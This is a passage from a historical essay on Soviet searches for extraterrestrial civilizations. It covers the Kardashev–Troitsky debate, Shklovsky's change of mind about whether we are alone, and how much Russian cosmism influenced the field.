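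Kardashev's answer was to move industry into space. Whether this meets Troitsky's objection depends on the transmitter's power. One that used the full power of a Type II civilization, at the Sun's distance from the Earth, would send the planet as much energy as the Sun does. A 10¹⁸-watt transmitter at the same distance would add only a few billionths of that. The ecological argument therefore applies to a Type II transmitter close to home, but not to a much weaker one that could still reach halfway across the Galaxy. A civilization might refuse to build even the weaker one, because the signal would use resources that could improve its own surroundings, and signalling to strangers might not be a high priority.

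The two kinds of search in the 1974 programme followed from these two views. A sender with limited power would have to aim a narrow beam at the Earth, so on Troitsky's view it made sense to examine nearby Sun-like stars one at a time. Kardashev's view was a reason to survey the whole sky and look closely at its strangest objects. In 1972, for instance, he and a colleague examined the radio emission from the centre of the Galaxy for signs of a transmitter, whose signal differs statistically from natural noise.

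Russian astronomers continued both kinds of search after the Soviet Union collapsed. Between 1994 and 2006 they used the RATAN-600 radio telescope in the North Caucasus to observe 47 stars, most of them similar to the Sun. A group that included Kardashev searched an infrared satellite catalogue for Dyson spheres and selected 98 candidates. They matched 40 to known kinds of astronomical object. They could not identify the other 58, but that does not mean those were artificial. A search for laser signals combined the two approaches by observing about 20 Sun-like stars within 80 light years and about 20 unusual objects, such as white dwarfs with featureless spectra. None of these searches has produced a confirmed signal, so they have not settled the argument between Kardashev and Troitsky.

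### Machine intelligence

In 1964 Ambartsumian raised another possibility, that evolution might lead to "cybernetic machines and automata". Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was popular among Soviet scientists at the time and influenced how they defined a civilization. Kardashev's definition mentions neither biology nor planets, so a society of machines could meet it just as a human one could. Another chapter of Kaplan's collection distinguished simple systems, which respond to their current surroundings, from complex ones, which respond to a forecast of their future surroundings. This distinction also does not depend on what a system is made of.

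Machine successors would matter for both disputes because they might outlive their makers, which would raise L, and might not need a warm planet, in which case a search limited to Sun-like stars could miss them. These consequences follow from Ambartsumian's idea, but nothing shows that he drew them himself.

Marvin Minsky was the participant best qualified to discuss machine intelligence in 1971, but the main histories, including those by Darling and by Gindilis and Gurvits, do not record what he said. Gindilis and Gurvits also leave him out of their list of leading participants. His attendance alone is not evidence that the conference took machine successors seriously.

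The more abstract approach continued at the next Soviet meeting, in October 1975, where participants discussed a formal definition of an "intelligent system". One speaker, I. M. Krein, worked at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, where her group studied how people might communicate with intelligent and highly organised systems. Artificial intelligence has since entered the discussion of L as a danger, and Cooper lists it with pandemics, climate change and authoritarianism among present fears about how long our civilization will last.

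### Shklovsky's change of mind

The 1975 meeting was a school for researchers at the Special Astrophysical Observatory, near the village of Zelenchukskaya in the North Caucasus. Kukharenko, a participant, reports in *Shkola-seminar po probleme CETI* that the discussion at Byurakan in 1971 had centred on probabilities, but that speakers in 1975 hardly mentioned them and talked instead about instruments, organic molecules in space and specific search projects.

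Shklovsky's talk was an exception. He said that as knowledge grew, the likely distance to any possible neighbours was rapidly increasing. Double and multiple stars, for example, had turned out to be much more common than astronomers had thought, which left fewer stars that might have inhabited planets. He concluded that we are apparently alone in the part of the universe we can study. Kukharenko thought this position logically unassailable, since humanity is the only civilization anyone knows of, but found it strange to hear it from the man who had written *Universe, Life, Intelligence*.

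The evidence from double stars could not support such a sweeping conclusion. Excluding nine out of ten stars would only reduce the 1971 estimate from a million to 100,000. Astronomers have also since found planets in double-star systems.

Shklovsky's case rested mainly on the absence of what he called a "cosmic miracle", an astronomical object that only intelligence could explain. If some civilizations survive and grow as Kardashev expected, the results should be visible, but nobody had seen any. Shklovsky also insisted on a "presumption of naturalness", meaning that astronomers should treat a source as natural until they have ruled out every natural explanation. CTA 102, a radio source once suspected of being artificial, had shown the need for this rule when it turned out to be a quasar.

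His 1964 position, that civilizations are common but die young, would also explain the silence. Astronomers cannot easily tell the two explanations apart, because the Drake equation gives the same number for many short-lived civilizations as for a few long-lived ones. But the 1964 explanation requires almost every civilization to fail, which Shklovsky's later view does not. In the earlier example, one survivor in a hundred was enough to produce a million old civilizations, and even one of those would be conspicuous if it had grown to Type III.

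Shklovsky's change of view angered many of his colleagues. Yuly Mentsin of the Sternberg Institute, writing in *NG-Nauka* (2021), finds their anger at this "apostasy" understandable, since Shklovsky had helped to organise the field's conferences. Shklovsky himself later called his former view "adolescent optimism". Mentsin considers the objection that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so conditions like the Earth's ought to recur. He replies that nobody knows exactly which conditions intelligence needs, and that the chance of another planet repeating the Earth's evolution exactly is negligible. This only partly answers the objection, because another planet could produce a technological civilization without repeating the Earth's history.

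Kardashev answered Shklovsky in 1977 with an article on search strategy in *Voprosy filosofii*, the philosophy journal that had published Shklovsky's argument the year before. Gindilis and Gurvits do not summarise the article, but Kardashev's earlier work contains an obvious reply. He estimated in 1969 that astronomers had covered very little of the useful spectrum, so their failure to find a supercivilization did not yet mean much. He did not change his mind, and the title of one of his 1986 papers refers to the "inevitability" of supercivilizations.

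Troitsky and two colleagues replied in the same journal in 1979. Troitsky's work on the limits of power also provides a direct answer to Shklovsky. If no civilization can build on the scale of a star or a galaxy, the lack of cosmic miracles is no guide to how many modest civilizations exist. Kardashev could not use this defence because he believed such construction was possible.

In 1981 Troitsky questioned the steady rate of births in the Drake equation. He proposed that life began only once in the history of the universe, at about the same time on every planet with suitable conditions. If 100 million civilizations then arose in the Galaxy over a billion years, the rate would again be 0.1 a year, and with an L of 10,000 years about 1,000 would exist at a time. But after the billion years no more would appear, and within roughly another 10,000 years the number would fall to zero. The idea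 might also help explain why nobody has seen a supercivilization, since no planet's life would have had a head start of billions of years. However, Troitsky had no direct evidence for a single beginning, and under his proposal the present number depends on when in that history we look.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem debated Shklovsky in the magazine *Znanie–Sila* in 1977. Gindilis and Gurvits record the exchange but not its arguments. Lem had already challenged Shklovsky and Kardashev's shared assumption that astronomers would recognise an advanced civilization by its works. In his novel *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a planet whose only inhabitant is a thinking ocean, and at first do not realise that it thinks. Mentsin draws the lesson that other worlds have probably developed so differently from ours that contact may be impossible, or may happen without our noticing. If so, astronomers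 could find no sign of other civilizations even if they existed.

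## How much did the conferences owe to Russian cosmism?

Many speakers at Byurakan assumed that a surviving civilization would grow and spread through space. Some writers connect that expectation with Russian cosmism, a family of ideas that give humanity an active role in transforming the cosmos. The evidence supports only a weak link. Soviet astronomers grew up with some of the same ideas, but their work on extraterrestrial civilizations had more immediate sources. The clearest contacts between SETI and cosmism came after the 1964 conference.

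### What cosmism was

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, believed that humanity's one "common task" was to bring back everyone who had ever died. In *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2016) explains how this belief led Fedorov to space travel. Fedorov thought that the particles of the dead had scattered through the universe, so people would have to go to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover them. The resurrected would also need more room to live than the Earth could provide. Fedorov called nature "our enemy" and wanted people to control the weather and steer the Earth like a giant spaceship.

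Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in provincial Kaluga, published the mathematics of rocket flight into space in 1903, but he wrote far more about philosophy than about rockets. Michael Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (2012) describes Tsiolkovsky's belief that all matter is alive. He thought that an atom sleeps in a stone, feels in an animal and becomes conscious in a brain, and that death is an illusion because atoms never perish. He wanted people to leave the Earth to escape overpopulation, asteroid impacts and the extinction of the Sun, and then to perfect themselves until they became a kind of immortal radiation. In his view, this perfected race would rid the universe of suffering by eliminating all animals, most plants and any people he considered defective.

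Tsiolkovsky also thought that intelligent life was common and that its advanced forms would spread beyond their home stars, which raised the question of why nobody had seen them. Lytkin and colleagues (1995), in *Tsiolkovsky, Russian Cosmism and Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, summarise his answer, which was that advanced beings could have come long ago and raised humans to their own level, but held back in the hope that humanity would develop something new to add to galactic civilization. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, note that Western researchers proposed similar answers in the 1970s. According to Hagemeister, Tsiolkovsky still believed that almost bodiless beings read people's thoughts and sent them signs in the sky, and he said he had seen such signs himself.

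The eminent geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) studied the biosphere, the layer of the Earth that living things inhabit and alter. He argued that human thought and labour had become a geological force and were turning the biosphere into a "noosphere", or sphere of mind. He also headed a government commission whose projects included harnessing solar energy. Siddiqi thinks Vernadsky had probably never heard of Fedorov.

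These three men did not form a school. Siddiqi traces the probable first printed use of "Russian cosmism" to a 1970 encyclopaedia entry on Vernadsky. In the late 1970s Svetlana Semenova and other philosophers took up the term to describe Fedorov's ideas, and later writers treated similarities between authors as evidence of a movement. The list of cosmists grew long, and *Noosfernyi proekt sotsioprirodnoi evolyutsii* (Oleinikov and Onosov, 1999) includes the playwright Alexander Sukhovo-Kobylin and the physicist Nikolai Umov.

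Even the best-known personal connection, between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky, is doubtful. The arts magazine Cabinet (2004) calls Tsiolkovsky a follower of Fedorov, who worked at a Moscow library that Tsiolkovsky used as a teenager. In the autobiography printed in 1939, Tsiolkovsky says that he "met" Fedorov there. Siddiqi checked the handwritten original, in which Tsiolkovsky says only that he noticed Fedorov. Tsiolkovsky credited the novelist Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets for space travel.

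### Signs of a link

Charbonneau makes the most direct claim of influence. According to Undark's review of her book, she writes that the Soviets embraced cosmism, roughly the idea that technology will carry humankind to a kind of utopia in space. Another review, Splice Today's *Sending Extraterrestrials a Message*, names Marxist dialectical materialism as a second influence on their belief in intelligent life elsewhere. Charbonneau interviewed scientists in Russia, which gives her claim some weight. But the archives she lists in an interview about *Mixed Signals* are American and British, and Undark gives no example of a Soviet researcher who credited a cosmist.

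Shklovsky came closest to sounding like a cosmist. He told the 1964 meeting that human activity would inevitably expand through all of "near-solar space", creating an artificial biosphere 10 to 15 orders of magnitude greater than humanity's natural habitat. If he meant volume, a biosphere at the upper figure would roughly fill the sphere inside the Earth's orbit, which has about 3 × 10¹⁵ times the volume of a layer of air 10 kilometres thick around the Earth. But the Sun gives off only about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so life in such a biosphere would have to be very thinly spread or use another source of energy.

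In a 1929 passage that Siddiqi quotes, Tsiolkovsky wrote that conquering the solar system would yield two billion times the Earth's "energy and life". That is nearly the whole output of the Sun, the power Kardashev assigned to a Type II civilization 35 years later.

The match is striking but weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who knows the Earth's size and its distance from the Sun can work out the ratio. For Type II, Kardashev also had a closer source in the Dyson sphere. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the idea of rebuilding a planetary system for its energy to science fiction of the 1930s.

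Shklovsky's vocabulary points more specifically to Vernadsky. He used "biosphere", a central term in Vernadsky's work, and by 1960 he was calling the period in which a planet has intelligent life its "psychozoic era". The American geologist Joseph LeConte had introduced that term in the 1870s, and Vernadsky cited him when writing about the noosphere. Shklovsky could have found it in either author or in an ordinary work of geology. If he did take it from Vernadsky, he was borrowing from a famous member of his own Academy, which would not show any interest in Fedorov's resurrection of the dead or Tsiolkovsky's living atoms.

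Readers could also learn Tsiolkovsky's ideas without reading his philosophy. SF Encyclopedia's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin* describes a 1960 Soviet collection of his fiction that includes a story about the inhabitants of the asteroid belt. In the early 1960s a Soviet magazine printed his *Zhivye sushchestva v kosmose* ("Living Beings in Space"). In their introduction, its editors looked ahead to the conquest of near-solar and then interstellar space. Shklovsky's phrase about "near-solar space" was therefore in popular use at the time, and he did not need to study a cosmist to use it.

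Participants discussed Tsiolkovsky directly at the Kaluga Readings, an annual conference on his work that began in 1966. Gindilis and Gurvits write that the philosophers Vadim Kazyutinsky, Vladimir Rubtsov and Arkady Ursul regularly presented work on extraterrestrial civilizations there. Gindilis and Gurvits see the theoretical papers given at Kaluga as, "in a way", further developments of the ideas of Tsiolkovsky and his younger friend Alexander Chizhevsky, who linked sunspots to events in human society. Ursul also helped edit a 1974 volume on Tsiolkovsky's ideas and spaceflight.

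This is good evidence that cosmism entered Soviet thinking about SETI, but it concerns philosophers rather than the astronomers who planned the searches. The Readings started two years after the first Byurakan conference. They could have influenced the second, in 1971, by which time they had been running for five years. Nikolai Gavriushin, a young Moscow graduate, gave a paper on the history of Russian cosmism at the Readings in 1970. But the 1971 conference agenda followed Drake's equation, and Gindilis and Gurvits report no discussion of Tsiolkovsky at Byurakan.

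The philosophers brought doubts as well as cosmist optimism. Tsiolkovsky had thought that more advanced beings were already communicating with humans. In the 1970s, however, Boris Panovkin argued that two civilizations with different systems of concepts could not come to understand each other through signals alone. Kazyutinsky took part in the debate that followed, which, according to Gindilis and Gurvits, led to a more rigorous view of the problem.

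### Closer sources

Gindilis and Gurvits give Tsiolkovsky an "especially important role" in the early history of Russian thinking about other worlds. But they trace the research that began around 1960 to Cocconi and Morrison's paper and the Soviet space programme. AIP describes Shklovsky's 1960 article as a response to the American paper, which he had read in Russian translation. He was well prepared to write it, since in 1948 he had calculated that the 21-centimetre radiation of hydrogen should be observable across the Galaxy.

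In the article, Shklovsky described matter organising itself from thin clouds of gas into stars, planets, life and finally intelligence, as if minds were an expected product of nature. The historian Gabriela Rădulescu argues that this made communication between civilizations look like the next stage in the same process. Cosmists had similar ideas, but the evolution of matter was also one of Shklovsky's main subjects as an astrophysicist.

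Shklovsky disagreed completely with the cosmists about whether intelligence lasts. Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1911 that "there is no end, neither for life nor for the intelligence" of man. Shklovsky held that everything that comes into being dies, including thinking matter. He calculated that if the psychozoic era, the period when a planet has intelligent life, lasted a million years on average, there might be only one or two such worlds within a hundred light years.

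Marxism is a more likely source for that view. In *Dialectics of Nature*, first published in Moscow in 1925, Friedrich Engels wrote that matter would inevitably destroy the thinking mind on Earth one day and just as inevitably produce it again elsewhere. This doctrine made belief in other intelligences respectable in the Soviet Union, but it also implied that they would die out. Shklovsky may not have had Engels in mind, but any Soviet scientist of his generation would have studied Marxist philosophy.

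Official ideology also offered a reason to expect expansion into space. Soviet leaders presented Sputnik and the first cosmonauts as the result of socialism, and Nikita Khrushchev called socialism the launch pad for Soviet spacecraft. Siddiqi points out that the cosmists and the Bolsheviks shared an ambition to master nature. A Soviet astronomer could therefore have got the idea that civilizations grow without limit from newspapers rather than from the cosmists.

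The cosmist explanation is further weakened by how hard the texts were to find. Fedorov's followers printed 480 copies of the first volume of his work and gave them to interested readers, and no substantial Soviet edition appeared until 1982. Tsiolkovsky published his philosophy himself in small booklets that soon became rare. The censors never banned them, but they were not widely reprinted until the mid-1980s. A determined reader could have found both men's work in 1964, but there is no evidence that the conference organisers did.

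Siddiqi looked for the influence of cosmism on the engineers and popularisers behind the Soviet space programme. He found no sign that they had drawn on the philosophy of Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky. Several instead remembered Yakov Perelman's popular science books. Siddiqi reports that of the hundreds of memoirs published in the 1990s, when authors could write freely, none contains any hint of mystical inspiration. His study does not cover SETI, so it cannot rule out an influence on Shklovsky or Kardashev, but it does make it unlikely that cosmism reached them through the space programme.

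Shklovsky rejected interstellar travel in 1964, whereas Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky both wanted people to go to the stars. This counts against a link to cosmism, but less strongly because his artificial biosphere would have required an enormous amount of spaceflight within the solar system, which was also Tsiolkovsky's first goal. Beyond the solar system, Shklovsky expected humanity to use radio rather than inhabit the universe as Tsiolkovsky had expected.

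### How the scale became a ladder

Many people now use Kardashev's types to describe how far humanity has to go rather than what astronomers might detect. His 1964 paper made this easy, because it put the Earth on the same scale as the civilizations he hoped to find and estimated when humanity might reach the higher types. The estimate was useful for the search because, if a civilization like ours could reach Type II within a few thousand years, older ones in a Galaxy billions of years old would have had plenty of time to do so.

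Sagan's revision took the change further by raising the threshold for Type I above humanity's present level, which made Type I a goal to aim for.

Later writers more openly applied ideas from the search for extraterrestrial civilizations to humanity's own future. Galántai, in *Long Futures and Type IV Civilizations*, uses Kardashev's types to consider humanity's possible future on a cosmological scale. *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* begins with the SETI question of why the sky is not full of visible civilizations, and treats advanced civilizations as a possible future for our own. *Lesson 9*, from a UC San Diego course, presents Dyson spheres among the engineering feats that "humans might aspire to".

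The scale itself does not justify the aspiration to climb it, since being easier to detect does not make a civilization better off. Anyone who recommends climbing it needs a separate reason, such as survival, knowledge or room for more people. The cosmists had such reasons, since Fedorov thought settling space was a duty to the dead and Tsiolkovsky thought it would lead to universal happiness. The scale is therefore closer to cosmism as a goal for humanity than it was as a guide for astronomers.

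Cosmism has a modern following among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that many of them consider Fedorov their "founding saint". Siddiqi finds that the cosmist revival has become intertwined with both transhumanism and Russian nationalism.

Hagemeister compares Tsiolkovsky's radiant, bodiless humanity to the future that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children* (1988), in which minds leave their bodies and live on in machines. He also compares it to the physicist Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). The ideas are alike, but Hagemeister does not show that either man took them from Tsiolkovsky. As late as 1995, Lytkin and colleagues wrote that Tsiolkovsky's late philosophical works were only then becoming available for study.

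Fedorov's modern admirers know his work mainly through the revival that Semenova and others began in the late 1970s. Kardashev's scale reached the public separately, through astronomers and popular science writers such as Sagan and Kaku. Someone who admires Fedorov and wants humanity to reach Type II may therefore have come across the two ideas independently.
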